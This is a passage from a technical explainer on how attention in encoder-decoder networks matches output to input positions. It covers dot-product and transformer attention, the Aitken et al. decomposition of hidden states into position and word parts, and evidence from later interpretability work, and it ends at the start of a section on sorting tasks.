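# How attention matches input and output positions in encoder-decoder networks, and what attention matrices show about how the network works

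## What attention computes and what an attention matrix shows

An encoder-decoder network is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French one or a recording into a transcript. The encoder reads the input, and the decoder writes the output one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. For every position in either sequence, the network holds a list of numbers called a hidden state. Attention links the encoder and decoder by giving every input position a weight for each output position. The weight sets how much of that input position's hidden state reaches the decoder. An attention matrix is a table of these weights, with one row for each output position and one column for each input position.

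In many trained networks, the large weights lie along a rough diagonal of the attention matrix, so the first output token goes with the first input token and the last with the last. Researchers call such a matching of positions an alignment, a term unrelated here to the aims or values of AI systems. How much the diagonal shows about how the network works depends on what the weights are and where they enter the calculation.

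### The single-vector problem

The earliest neural encoder-decoder translation systems had no attention. The encoder encoded the whole sentence as one fixed-length vector, and the decoder generated the translation from that vector. Some encoders were convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring words. Others were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time and update a hidden state at each step, so the last state represents the whole sentence. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used four stacked layers of LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that help it hold information over many steps, and represented every sentence as 8,000 numbers, regardless of its length.

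Encoding the source sentence as a fixed-length vector seemed to hurt translations of long sentences. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) trained a recurrent model to translate English into French and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. The model scored 20.99 on test sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.92 on the whole test set. Moses, a conventional system that translates phrase by phrase, scored 32.00 and 33.30 respectively. In one long example, the model left out a quoted question about which phone number to call and the closing mention of China and India, and ended with words about governance and democracy that were not in the source. Cho and colleagues suggested that the fixed vector is too small, so a network may "sacrifice" some topics to keep others. But they had trained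 only on sentences of up to 30 words, which could hurt translations of long sentences with any architecture.

Sutskever and colleagues mostly avoided this problem, and their model did well on long sentences. They fed in each source sentence backwards and used a vector with eight times as many numbers. Reversing the sentences raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6. They tentatively suggested that reversal makes training easier by putting the first source words close to the first output words.

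In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) conjectured that encoding the source sentence in a single fixed-length vector was a bottleneck. Their model instead keeps one hidden state for every input word. Before producing each output word, the decoder compares its own state with all the encoder states and uses the results to compute a weighted sum of them, called the context vector. The paper describes this as a search through the source sentence. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the model had a BLEU score of 26.75, compared with 17.82 for a fixed-vector model, and its translations did not deteriorate on sentences of 50 words or more. When trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, it still scored 21.50, higher than the fixed-vector model trained on longer ones.

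Part of that gain may not come from attention. Bahdanau and colleagues also gave their encoder a second recurrent network, so that one network read the sentence forwards and the other backwards. The best single LSTM of Sutskever and colleagues, without attention but with a larger vocabulary, scored 30.59 on the same test set, against 28.45 for the attention model after its longest training. The second encoder network also affects what an attention matrix shows. The hidden state at each word combines the states of both networks, so it contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong emphasis on nearby words. A weight in column 5 therefore applies to the state at position 5, which contains information about other words as well as the fifth.

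### One step of dot-product attention

Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, simplified the calculation, and the simplest of the variants they tried is the easiest to follow. Write $h^D_s$ for the decoder's hidden state at output position $s$, and $h^E_t$ for the encoder's hidden state at input position $t$, with $T$ input positions in all. The attention score is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply their matching entries and add up the products), which is large when both are long and point the same way:

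$$a_{st} = h^D_s \cdot h^E_t$$

Bahdanau and colleagues had obtained the score from a small neural network instead, and had used the decoder state from one step earlier. In both versions a function called softmax then turns the scores of one row into attention weights. It raises the number $e$ to each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1 over the input positions:

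$$\alpha_{st} = \frac{e^{a_{st}}}{e^{a_{s1}} + e^{a_{s2}} + \dots + e^{a_{sT}}}$$

The context vector is the sum of the encoder states, each multiplied by its weight:

$$c_s = \alpha_{s1} h^E_1 + \alpha_{s2} h^E_2 + \dots + \alpha_{sT} h^E_T$$

To produce a word in the last step, Luong and colleagues join the context vector to the decoder state, multiply the result by a learned matrix, and apply a function that maps every entry into the range from −1 to 1. They then multiply by a second learned matrix to get a score for each word in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Because the decoder state carries a record of the words already written, the network can produce some words, such as the second half of a fixed expression, with little information from the context vector.

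If a decoder state's scores against three input tokens are 2, 0 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.39. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the three encoder states are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), the context vector is about (0.79, 0.21).

A few properties of softmax affect how such a row looks in a plot. The weights depend only on the gaps between scores, so scores of 12, 10 and 10 give the same row as 2, 0 and 0. Larger gaps put more of the weight on the highest score. The first weight is 0.96 for scores of 4, 0 and 0, but 0.58 for scores of 1, 0 and 0. In an input of 50 tokens, one score of 2 against 49 zeros gives a weight of only 0.13, so a pale row may result from a long input as much as from a weak preference. The weights in a row always add up to 1, even when nothing in the input is relevant to the next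 token.

### Queries, keys, values and heads

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence and built a network, the transformer, out of attention and simple feed-forward layers. In the calculation above, an encoder state has two roles: it determines the score, and it supplies the content of the context vector. The transformer separates these roles with learned matrices. One matrix turns the decoder state into a query, $q_s$. Two others turn each encoder state into a key, $k_t$, and a value, $v_t$. The weights come from queries and keys,

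$$\alpha_{st} = \mathrm{softmax}_t\left(\frac{q_s \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

and the decoder receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Vaswani and colleagues explain the division with a small calculation. If the entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 entries its typical size is 8. Scores that large would push nearly all the weight onto one position, and they suspected that training would then stall, because the softmax hardly responds to small changes there. An attention matrix holds the $\alpha_{st}$ and nothing about the values, which is one reason why a large weight can pass on very little.

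A transformer runs this calculation many times. Each layer has several heads, separate copies of the attention calculation with their own query, key and value matrices. Another learned matrix combines their outputs. Attention from decoder positions to encoder positions is called cross-attention. The original model has 8 cross-attention heads in each of its 6 decoder layers, so it produces 48 attention matrices between output and input for every sentence pair. The encoder and decoder also use self-attention, in which positions in the same sequence exchange information, and this adds another 96 matrices.

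What is called "the attention matrix" of a transformer therefore depends on whether the author shows one head, an average over the heads of a layer, or an average over all heads and layers. If one head has a diagonal and another puts all its weight on the final full stop, their average has both features at half strength and matches neither head's calculation. Picking the tidiest of the 48 matrices is also risky, because one of that many may look orderly on a given sentence by chance. Self-attention also makes the columns harder to interpret, because every position in the transformer's encoder can draw on every other position in each of the six layers. By the time the decoder reads the state at position 5, that state may hold information from anywhere in the sentence.

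### Where cross-attention is in use in 2026

Speech recognition relies heavily on cross-attention. In March 2026, Cohere released an encoder-decoder recogniser with cross-attention and 2 billion parameters, more than 90% of them in the encoder (Cohere, 2026). It took first place on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, with an average word error rate of 5.42%. Cohere has since adapted it to Arabic, in a model dated July 2026. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2026) compared six recognisers in *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition*. Two of them, Whisper and Canary, use cross-attention. The other four place the encoded sound in the same sequence as the text and feed both to a large language model. These four still have attention weights between text and sound, but the weights are part of the decoder's self-attention, where those on sound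 and earlier text together sum to 1.

Translation also uses both designs. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes decoder-only and encoder-decoder versions of Meta's translation system for 1,600 languages. The encoder-decoder version translates from those 1,600 languages into about 250.

*T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) presented open, general-purpose encoder-decoders for text and images, the largest with about 4 billion parameters each in its encoder and decoder. Google's announcement recommends them for quick experiments and for use on devices. Plots of their attention weights can mislead, because the models merge cross-attention with the decoder's self-attention to save parameters. Each decoder layer attends to earlier decoder states and all encoder states "under a single normalization", as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language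 Models* (2026) describes it. Suppose the three input tokens again score 2, 0 and 0, and two decoder positions score 2 and 0. The input weights are then about 0.42, 0.06 and 0.06, and add up to only 0.53. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the earlier 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, but hides that almost half the weight went to the decoder's own text.

### Reading a matrix by its shape

In the attention matrices described here, rows are output positions, counted from the top, and columns are input positions, counted from the left. Most of the patterns people find have one of a few shapes, and each shape shows a relation between output and input positions.

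| Shape | Input position with most of the weight in row *s* | Relation between positions |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | *s*, or close to it | Output and input run in the same order |
| Reversed diagonal | *T* + 1 − *s* | The output runs through the input backwards |
| Diagonal with local swaps | *s*, except inside short blocks | Same order overall, a different order within some phrases |
| Shifted diagonal | *s* + *k*, with *k* fixed | Same order, at a constant offset |
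| Vertical stripe | The same position in many rows | Many output positions share one input position |
| Even spread | None; each gets about 1/*T* | No input position stands out |

The plain diagonal is clearest on artificial tasks. In *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to replace each letter of a sequence with its number in the alphabet, so that B, A, C, A, D becomes 2, 1, 3, 1, 4. The input and output have the same length and order, and the trained networks put most of the weight of row *s* on column *s*. They also trained a network to give the output in reverse order, where a reversed diagonal would be expected. In speech, the input has far more positions than the output, so each token covers a stretch of sound, and the line still runs from corner to corner.

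Bahdanau and colleagues showed attention matrices for four English sentences and their French translations. Each matrix has strong weights along the diagonal, with some departures from it. In one sentence, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne". The row for "zone" has its weight on "Area", two columns ahead, and the next two rows each move back one column, forming a short reversed diagonal. In another, "the man" becomes "l'homme", and the row for "l'" spreads its weight over both English words, which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun. These plots are weak evidence of how common the diagonal is across languages, because they cover only four sentences and English and French have similar word order.

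Some patterns in an attention matrix come from how its rows and columns are arranged rather than from the network. Luong and colleagues fed the source sentence in backwards, so a plot with columns in the order the encoder read them would show an ordinary diagonal as a reversed one. Labeling can also shift the diagonal. At each step, their decoder reads the previous output word, computes its state and attention weights, and then predicts the next word. The weights can be assigned to either the word just read or the word about to be predicted, and the two choices give matrices that are offset by one row. With dot-product scores, Luong and colleagues matched the weights to the word just read. When a diagonal is off by one, it makes sense to check this choice before looking for a cause in the network.

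Their plots also contain vertical stripes at the word "reality" and at the full stop. The full stop came first in the input because the source was reversed. They described the pattern as a tendency to refer back to the beginning of the source sequence. Stripes on full stops and end-of-sentence tokens are common, and those positions often pass on very little information.

When all the weights in a row of an attention matrix are about 1/*T*, the context vector is roughly the plain average of the encoder states (or of the values, in a transformer). Attention is still contributing in this case, because the average can carry information about which words the sentence contains. The even row shows only that the head doesn't single out any position at that step.

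### Three claims a diagonal may seem to support

A reader can take a diagonal in an attention matrix as support for three different claims. The first is that output position *s* corresponds to input position *s*, as a word does to its translation. The second is that the network relied on the input at position *s* when it produced output *s*. The third is that the network solves the task in a certain way, for instance by keeping track of positions. These claims need different evidence, and none of them follows from the one before it.

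Correspondence is the easiest to check, because people can mark which words translate each other. Luong and colleagues made their models reproduce the reference translations of 508 English-German sentence pairs, took the source word with the highest weight for each target word, and compared the result with links drawn by people. Their best models had an alignment error rate of 0.34, where lower is better, compared with 0.32 for the Berkeley Aligner, a program built only to align words. This is decent evidence that the weights found corresponding words, but weaker evidence about anything else. One possible reason is that better translation did not come with better alignment in these results. A combination of eight models translated better than any single one but had the same error rate as one of the single models.

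An attention matrix can also reflect a design decision. For that model, Luong and colleagues assumed that source and target run roughly in parallel, so they allowed output position *s* to put weight only on input positions within ten places of *s*. This restricted the weights to a band around the diagonal before training began, and only the pattern inside the band could show what the network had learned.

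Saying that the decoder used a position goes further than saying that the position received weight, and authors often make the stronger claim inadvertently. *Decoding the decoder* (2026), a paper on turning recordings from electrodes in the brain into text, presents cross-attention maps as a way to interpret "which neural timesteps contribute to specific phoneme or word predictions". The maps show which time steps received weight, but how much those steps contributed, if at all, also depends on what the encoder states at those steps contained and on how much the decoder drew from its own state. The same paper observes that the attention of its word decoder lags behind that of its phoneme decoder, and takes the lag as a sign that evidence accumulates over time, which is a claim about the network's method.

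Testing whether a network uses information requires changing something and checking whether the output changes. *SpeechSplice* (2026) reports such a test on T5Gemma-TTS, an encoder-decoder that turns text into speech. Replacing the encoder's hidden states at the positions of a chosen expression made the speech sound very different in English, Japanese and Chinese. When cross-attention to those positions was blocked, the same replacement made almost no difference. So the information did travel from those positions through cross-attention, a conclusion that doesn't depend on how any attention matrix looks. The result doesn't show whether the size of an attention weight measures the size of a contribution. The acoustic measure also shows only that the speech changed, not whether it moved closer to the intended pronunciation.

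Even perfect evidence that a network uses the inputs it attends to would not show how it finds them, as the letter-to-number task illustrates. The network could match positions directly, attending to the third input for the third output. It could also use look-up, finding the letter whose number it has just written and moving one place to the right. On a sequence without repeated letters, both methods use the same inputs and give the same diagonal. On B, A, C, A, D, they give different results. After writing the first 1, a look-up network would find the letter A at positions 2 and 4 and would have to divide its weight between positions 3 and 5, while a position-matching network would attend only to position 3. In one of their main experiments, Aitken and colleagues used only three different input words in sequences of 15 to 20, so repeats were unavoidable. A clean diagonal there is evidence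 against the simplest form of look-up, but it does not rule out a version that remembers several earlier outputs. To determine which method the network used, they had to decompose the hidden states and find which part produced the attention scores.

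## How position signals produce a diagonal

Aitken and colleagues split every hidden state into a part that depends only on position, a part that depends only on the word at that position, and a remainder. They checked which parts produce the attention scores to find out whether their networks match positions or look up letters. On the letters-to-numbers task, the scores come almost entirely from the position parts.

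### Splitting a hidden state by averaging

The method needs only a trained network and a set of test sequences. Run the network on all of them and collect the encoder's hidden states. The temporal component at position $t$ is the average of the states at that position, whatever words stood there:

$$\mu^E_t = \frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{\alpha} h^E_{t,\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ indexes the test sequences, and the sum covers only the $M_t$ sequences that have a position $t$, so the empty positions after a short sequence don't affect the average.

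To get the input component of a word $x$, subtract the temporal component from every state and average what is left over all $N_x$ occurrences of $x$, at any position in any sequence:

$$\chi^E_x = \frac{1}{N_x}\sum_{(t,\alpha)\,:\,x_{t,\alpha}=x}\left(h^E_{t,\alpha}-\mu^E_t\right)$$

The delta component is whatever remains of one particular state:

$$\Delta h^E_t = h^E_t - \mu^E_t - \chi^E_x$$

The decoder's components $\mu^D_s$, $\chi^D_y$ and $\Delta h^D_s$ are computed in the same way. Here $y$ is the word the decoder produced at the previous step and reads at step $s$.

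Suppose hidden states were single numbers and the vocabulary had two equally common words, A and B. A gives 5 at position 1 and 9 at position 2, while B gives 3 and 7. The temporal components are then 4 and 8, and the input components are +1 for A and −1 for B. These add up to the hidden states exactly, so every delta is zero. If A gave 11 at position 2 instead of 9, the temporal components would be 4 and 9, and the input components would be +1.5 and −1.5. Every state would then have a delta of +0.5 or −0.5, because the states for A and B would differ more at position 2 than at position 1. In a real network, the delta also contains all the state's information about the other words in its sequence, since neither average depends on those words.

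This split resembles two-way analysis of variance, which separates the effects of two factors on a measurement. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) makes the same comparison for a very similar split. The split can be applied to any network, even one that ignores position altogether, so the existence of the three parts proves nothing about the network. It becomes informative when the delta is small, or when most of the products between components vanish from the attention score.

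In a network without recurrence, the hidden state is a function of the word's vector plus a code for its position. If that function were linear, the effects of word and position would add, and the averages would capture both exactly. Aitken and colleagues used nonlinear networks, so they had to measure how much the delta matters.

### The attention score as nine products

With each state in three parts, the attention score becomes

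$$a_{st} = \left(\mu^D_s + \chi^D_y + \Delta h^D_s\right)\cdot\left(\mu^E_t + \chi^E_x + \Delta h^E_t\right)$$

and multiplying out the brackets gives nine dot products.

| | Input position | Input word | Encoder remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output position** | $\mu^D_s\cdot\mu^E_t$ | $\mu^D_s\cdot\chi^E_x$ | $\mu^D_s\cdot\Delta h^E_t$ |
| **Word just written** | $\chi^D_y\cdot\mu^E_t$ | $\chi^D_y\cdot\chi^E_x$ | $\chi^D_y\cdot\Delta h^E_t$ |
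| **Decoder remainder** | $\Delta h^D_s\cdot\mu^E_t$ | $\Delta h^D_s\cdot\chi^E_x$ | $\Delta h^D_s\cdot\Delta h^E_t$ |

Different ways of solving a task make different cells large. A network that counts places needs only $\mu^D_s\cdot\mu^E_t$, which does not depend on the words. Simple look-up would rely on $\chi^D_y\cdot\Delta h^E_t$, because it matches the word the decoder has just written with a record of the word at $t-1$ in the encoder state at position $t$, and only the remainder can hold that record. When the task is to sort a list alphabetically, the large cell is $\Delta h^D_s\cdot\chi^E_x$. To compare the cells, Aitken and colleagues divided the absolute value of each product by the sum of all nine absolute values. They used absolute values because products of opposite sign would otherwise cancel.

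Softmax then turns the scores into weights. The main text of their paper describes a softmax down a column of the matrix, over output positions, but the formula in the appendix normalises along a row, over encoder positions. Normalising along a row is what makes the context vector a weighted average of the encoder states. It also means that any product with the same value at every $t$ has no effect on the weights.

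### One task, three networks

The letters-to-numbers task used three input words and sequences of 15 to 20 words. Each word was drawn independently, so it gave no clue to its neighbours. The network therefore could not guess an output from context and had to get each one from the corresponding input word.

Aitken and colleagues trained three networks on this task. The first was a recurrent encoder-decoder with dot-product attention, built from gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The second, an attention-only network, used the same cells without recurrent connections between steps, so it was given position codes to supply information about order. It amounts to a transformer with one head and no self-attention. The third was recurrent but had no attention, so its decoder received only the encoder's last state.

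In the recurrent network with attention, the encoder's temporal components trace out an approximate circle as the position advances. The decoder's temporal components trace out another, and the two curves match best where $s=t$. The word-dependent parts of the decoder state are much smaller than its temporal component, so for this task $h^D_s\approx\mu^D_s$. In the encoder the delta is negligible and the word part is not, so $h^E_t\approx\mu^E_t+\chi^E_x$. Seven of the nine products are then close to zero. The two that remain are

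$$a_{st}\approx\mu^D_s\cdot\mu^E_t+\mu^D_s\cdot\chi^E_x$$

The product $\mu^D_s\cdot\chi^E_x$ could still spoil the diagonal. If the input component of the letter A leaned towards the decoder's position vector at step 7, every A in the sequence would attract extra weight at step 7, wherever it stood. But the temporal and input components turned out to be close to orthogonal. Vectors at right angles have a dot product of zero, so this product drops out as well, and the score reduces to $\mu^D_s\cdot\mu^E_t$. Words have no say in where the weight goes. (On harder tasks the networks give up some of this orthogonality, and particular words do then attract or repel weight.)

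The input words matter after the attention weights are set. The output layer has a readout vector for each output word, and the dot product of that vector with the context vector contributes to the word's score. After training, the readout vector for 1 pointed in the same direction as the input component of A, and the other pairs aligned in the same way. So the input components and readout vectors together encode which output word each input word maps to, while the temporal components determine the input position where this mapping is applied. The three input components form a triangle around zero. They must sum to roughly zero because the temporal component already includes the average over words.

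This network's output layer also receives the decoder's own state, which could in principle supply the answer without attention. Aitken and colleagues found that the readout vectors for the decoder state were nearly the same for every word except the end-of-sentence token. The decoder state therefore raised or lowered the scores of all the translations together, which barely changes their relative probabilities after softmax. The context vector contributed several times more to the gap between the best and second-best word. For this task, then, the information that determines the translation reaches the output mainly through the diagonal attention.

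### Where the attention-only network gets its positions

The attention-only network gave qualitatively the same picture, with matching position curves and a dictionary in the word parts. Its positions come from the sine and cosine codes of the original transformer. Each pair of entries in a code holds $\sin(\omega t)$ and $\cos(\omega t)$ for one frequency $\omega$, and the encoder and decoder use the same codes. The dot product of two codes is therefore

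$$p_s\cdot p_t=\sum_{\omega}\left[\sin(\omega s)\sin(\omega t)+\cos(\omega s)\cos(\omega t)\right]=\sum_{\omega}\cos\big(\omega(s-t)\big)$$

Every cosine in the sum is largest at $s=t$, so the raw codes already favour a diagonal. *TENER* (2019), a paper on recognising names in text, points out that the product depends only on the distance between the positions. It tends to fall as the distance grows, though not steadily. It is also the same for a position three places ahead and one three places behind, which the survey *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) describes as being unaware of direction. This symmetry does not prevent a plain diagonal, but a shifted one requires learned weights to rotate one set of codes relative to the other.

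The attention-only result is slightly weaker evidence about orthogonality than the recurrent result. Aitken and colleagues rotated the attention-only network's position codes by a random matrix beforehand so that they would not line up with the word vectors, which made it easier to keep position and word separate. The recurrent network separated them without this step.

### A worked example with five positions

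Suppose the position vectors are arrows of length 4 in a plane. Encoder and decoder arrows start in the same direction and turn 30 degrees with each step. The dot product of two arrows is 4 × 4 times the cosine of the angle between them. It is 16 for the same position, 13.86 for neighbours and 8 for positions two steps apart.

The decoder's third step therefore has scores of 8, 13.86, 16, 13.86 and 8 against five input positions. The exponentials of these scores, relative to the largest, are 0.0003, 0.117, 1, 0.117 and 0.0003, and they add up to about 1.235. Dividing by this sum gives the middle position a weight of about 0.81, each neighbour about 0.09 and the two ends almost nothing. In the first row of the matrix, the weight on the diagonal is higher, about 0.89, because the first position has only one neighbour. The corners of a diagonal can therefore look sharper than the middle even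 when the network treats them the same way.

We can add words to the example by giving each encoder state two more entries for a word vector. The vectors for A, B and C have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. The decoder states have zeros in those two entries, so the word vector adds nothing to the dot product and the score doesn't depend on the word. The inputs B, A, C, A, B and A, A, A, A, A therefore produce exactly the same attention matrix.

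The context vector changes. For the input B, A, C, A, B, the word part of the context vector at the third step is 0.81 of C's arrow plus 0.19 of A's, with a trace of B's. If the readout vectors for 1, 2 and 3 equal the arrows for A, B and C, the three output words score about −0.22, −0.50 and 0.71, so the network correctly writes 3. The diagonal is somewhat blurred, with nearly a fifth of the weight on neighbouring positions that hold a different letter, but it is sharp enough for this task.

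How sharp the diagonal is depends on the length of the arrows as well as the angle between them. With arrows of length 2, the middle weight falls from 0.81 to 0.41. Longer sequences also need longer arrows. At 30 degrees a step, position 13 points the same way as position 1, so 20 positions need smaller steps, such as 15 degrees. Keeping neighbours as well separated with 15-degree steps takes arrows about twice as long.

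### Testing the explanation

Matching curves could be a by-product of the averaging, so the evidence for position matching depends on what happens when the task or the network changes. The easiest change is to reverse the output, so that B, A, C, A, D becomes 4, 1, 3, 1, 2. Aitken and colleagues trained new attention networks on this version and found the same components, except that one of the two position curves was reversed. The decoder's first temporal component lined up with the encoder's last, which gives a reversed diagonal. In the worked example, the decoder's arrow would start at the encoder's fifth direction and turn backwards. This explanation fits best when all sequences have the same length. If lengths vary, the matching position $T+1-s$ changes with $T$, so a component that depends only on $s$ cannot determine it.

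Another test feeds the trained networks zeros in place of every input, leaving only recurrence, or only the position codes, to drive the hidden states. The resulting states stayed close to the temporal components. Relative to the length of the states, the average difference was 0.07 in the encoder and 0.08 in the decoder of the attention-only network, and 0.07 and 0.19 in the recurrent network with attention. The largest of these, 0.19, would amount to about 11 degrees if all of it were a turn along the curve, roughly a third of a step in the worked example. On a harder artificial task, the differences ranged from 0.11 to 0.21. So each step moves the recurrent network's state along the curve whether or not the network receives a word.

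The strongest evidence against look-up comes from a test in which Aitken and colleagues replaced all the decoder's word inputs with zeros. Look-up needs the word the decoder has just written, which the decoder normally reads as input. The trained attention-only network still translated 100% of the words correctly without it, which rules out look-up in that network, including the kind that remembers several earlier outputs. Its design had already made look-up unlikely, because without recurrence an encoder state cannot hold the previous letter. The recurrent network could have used look-up, but they report no such test for it. The small word-dependent part of its decoder state and the zero-input curves are good but less direct evidence that it doesn't.

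The pattern also appeared in other architectures. In a network with learned query, key and value matrices, as in a transformer, the temporal components aligned after passing through the query and key matrices, and their product still dominated the scores. Networks with a plain feed-forward layer in place of GRU cells with their recurrent connections removed gave the same result and reached 100% accuracy, as did networks with a simpler recurrent cell that has a single gate. All of these networks were small, with one attention head and a three-word vocabulary.

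### The LSTM exception

When Aitken and colleagues built the recurrent network with attention from LSTM cells, it also reached 100% accuracy, but unlike the other combinations, its attention matrix was not diagonal at the top. For the first few outputs, the decoder put its attention weight on the encoder's final state.

In this matrix, the decoder attends to the last input position when it translates the first few words. The words are independent of each other, so the decoder can't be getting the first few from the last word itself. The LSTM encoder must have carried them to the end of the sequence, where the decoder retrieved them. The LSTM's hidden states support this explanation. They clustered much less tightly around the input components of their own words than the GRU's did, as they should if they also contain earlier words.

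The attention-only network built from LSTM cells had the ordinary diagonal. It has no recurrence, so it cannot carry the first word to the last state. The exception therefore requires both an LSTM and recurrence, which is consistent with an encoder that moves information between positions.

Such a move is easy to notice on this task because every output has only one source. In a translation model, a row with its weight on the final full stop could mean that the decoder needs nothing from the input at that step, or that the encoder has stored useful information there. The attention weights are the same in both cases, but a simple way to tell them apart is to change an early word and check whether the final state changes in a way that affects the output. The exception also shows that a network can solve a one-to-one task perfectly without a complete diagonal.

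### Why the method reveals little without attention

The recurrent network without attention also solved the task, but splitting its states into components explained almost nothing about how. Its temporal components were close together for adjacent steps, and the encoder's last one was next to the decoder's first because the decoder starts from the encoder's final state. However, the encoder's and decoder's temporal components did not match position for position. This network has no attention scores that depend on such a match, so training does not favor one.

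The dictionary part of the account fails for a different reason. The sum $\mu^E_t+\chi^E_x$ depends only on the position and the current word, so with 20 positions and three words it can take only 60 values. But the encoder's last state has to carry the whole sequence to the decoder, and there are more than 14 million possible sequences of 15 words alone. Nearly everything the decoder needs is therefore in the delta, which the method leaves unexplained. Aitken and colleagues found that the encoder states form a tree instead. Each new word moves the state down one of several branches, and each complete sequence ends at its own leaf. The decoder kept the paths of different outputs apart even when their remaining words were the same, so it did not simply run through the tree in reverse.

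Later work shows what such a delta can contain. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs of different sizes to repeat up to nine random tokens from a single stored state. They then tried to replace one token in that state with another and checked whether the output changed to match. In networks with 1,024 entries per state, each position had its own set of directions, and replacing the contents of those directions worked every time. In networks with 48 or 64 entries, the same edit never worked. Those networks stored every token in the same directions but at a different scale for each position, and an edit at the right scale worked 83% to 87% of the time. With 128 entries, the size Aitken and colleagues used for their recurrent networks, the edit by separate directions worked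 1% of the time and the edit by scale 89%. Aitken and colleagues used a different task, so their network may not have used the same scheme. Averaging by position and current word would reveal neither scheme, because both store words that the network read earlier.

### Position curves in large language models

Song and Zhong found similar curves in language models that weren't built for toy tasks. They averaged the hidden states of several models by position, at every layer. The averages form a smooth curve, often a spiral, that takes up only about ten dimensions. In GPT-2, the curve is nearly orthogonal to the part of the state that varies with the text. They average that part over a whole passage, so it reflects topic more than the individual word. They also split the attention scores into four products instead of nine. The product of position with position dominated in heads that attend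 to neighbouring tokens, while the product of content with content dominated in heads that attend to earlier copies of the same token. Plots of the weights alone would not have shown this difference in cause.

On the same web text, the size of the position part relative to the whole hidden state was 0.84 in GPT-2 but only 0.14 in Llama 2. The difference is probably because Llama 2 adds no position code to its hidden states. It uses rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so much of the position signal first appears in the attention calculation. Averaging hidden states would miss that signal, so a small position part in such a model is weak evidence that attention ignores position.

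Testing the scores directly avoids this problem. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define a head as positional on a given input if shuffling the key vectors among the positions leaves the score at each position unchanged. They define it as symbolic if every score moves with its key vector. The networks on the letters-to-numbers task are close to purely positional by these definitions. Urrutia and colleagues also prove that a head can be both only if it spreads its weight evenly, because a score that depends only on the position and also only on the word must be the same everywhere. In a small Gemma 2 model, they swapped blocks of a long list of names and colours. The weights of some heads stayed in place, those of others followed the blocks, and heads that scored high on both measures had nearly even weights, consistent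 with the proof. The same swap is an easy first test of whether a diagonal depends on position.

Learned query and key matrices can also rotate one curve to align with another. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line on one curve and the line width on another. In the hidden states, matching counts on the two curves have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction. After one head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity is close to 1, and it peaks where the count is slightly below the width. The rotation therefore produces a shifted diagonal between the two counts, and the head gives a large weight to the previous line break just before the current line is full.

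Gurnee and colleagues also edited the model's character count by replacing the average state for 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed the model's decision about the line break. This is stronger evidence than matching curves because it shows the model uses the position on the curve. The comparison with encoder-decoder attention is limited because this model uses self-attention, has no separate encoder, and counts characters rather than tokens.

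### Copying by look-up

Copying a sequence is also a one-to-one task, but large language models seem to solve it differently. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made from two symbols, all short enough to fit easily into the models' context windows. All three models failed on a substantial share of the strings. In a further test, the strings repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols up to a length of 1,000, with some symbols randomly changed. The more exact repeats a string contained, the less often the models copied it correctly.

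Repeated symbols don't confuse a model that copies by counting positions, but a model that searches for the last few symbols it wrote and copies whatever follows them can continue from the wrong match. Wen and colleagues conjecture that language models copy by this kind of search, and they attribute it to the position codes. When input and output share one sequence, the distance from an output symbol back to its source grows with the length of the input. Rotary codes handle fixed distances well, but this distance varies between inputs.

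Their remedy is to number the text in rows and columns, starting a new row at every line break. A symbol and its copy are then in the same column, or a fixed number of columns apart, whatever the length of the string. One-layer models with this numbering perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times as long as those they had trained on. The encoder-decoders of Aitken and colleagues already have a similar numbering, because the encoder and decoder each count from the beginning of their own sequence. The third output goes with the third input at every length, so matching position signals in the encoder and decoder are enough to locate the right input.

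## How networks attend away from the diagonal

In most tasks, unlike the letters-to-numbers task, the input position that the network should attend to also depends on the words themselves. Aitken and colleagues trained networks on three such tasks: sorting letters, carrying out short commands, and translating English into French. The position parts of the hidden states contributed less to the attention scores when the attention matrices varied more from input to input.

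### Sorting by content

When a network sorts B, C, A, D into A, B, C, D, its four outputs come from input positions 3, 1, 2 and 4. For the list C, A, D, B, they come from positions 2, 4, 1 and 3. Over many shuffled lists, each output comes from every input position equally often, so an attention score that depended only on position could not favour the right input.

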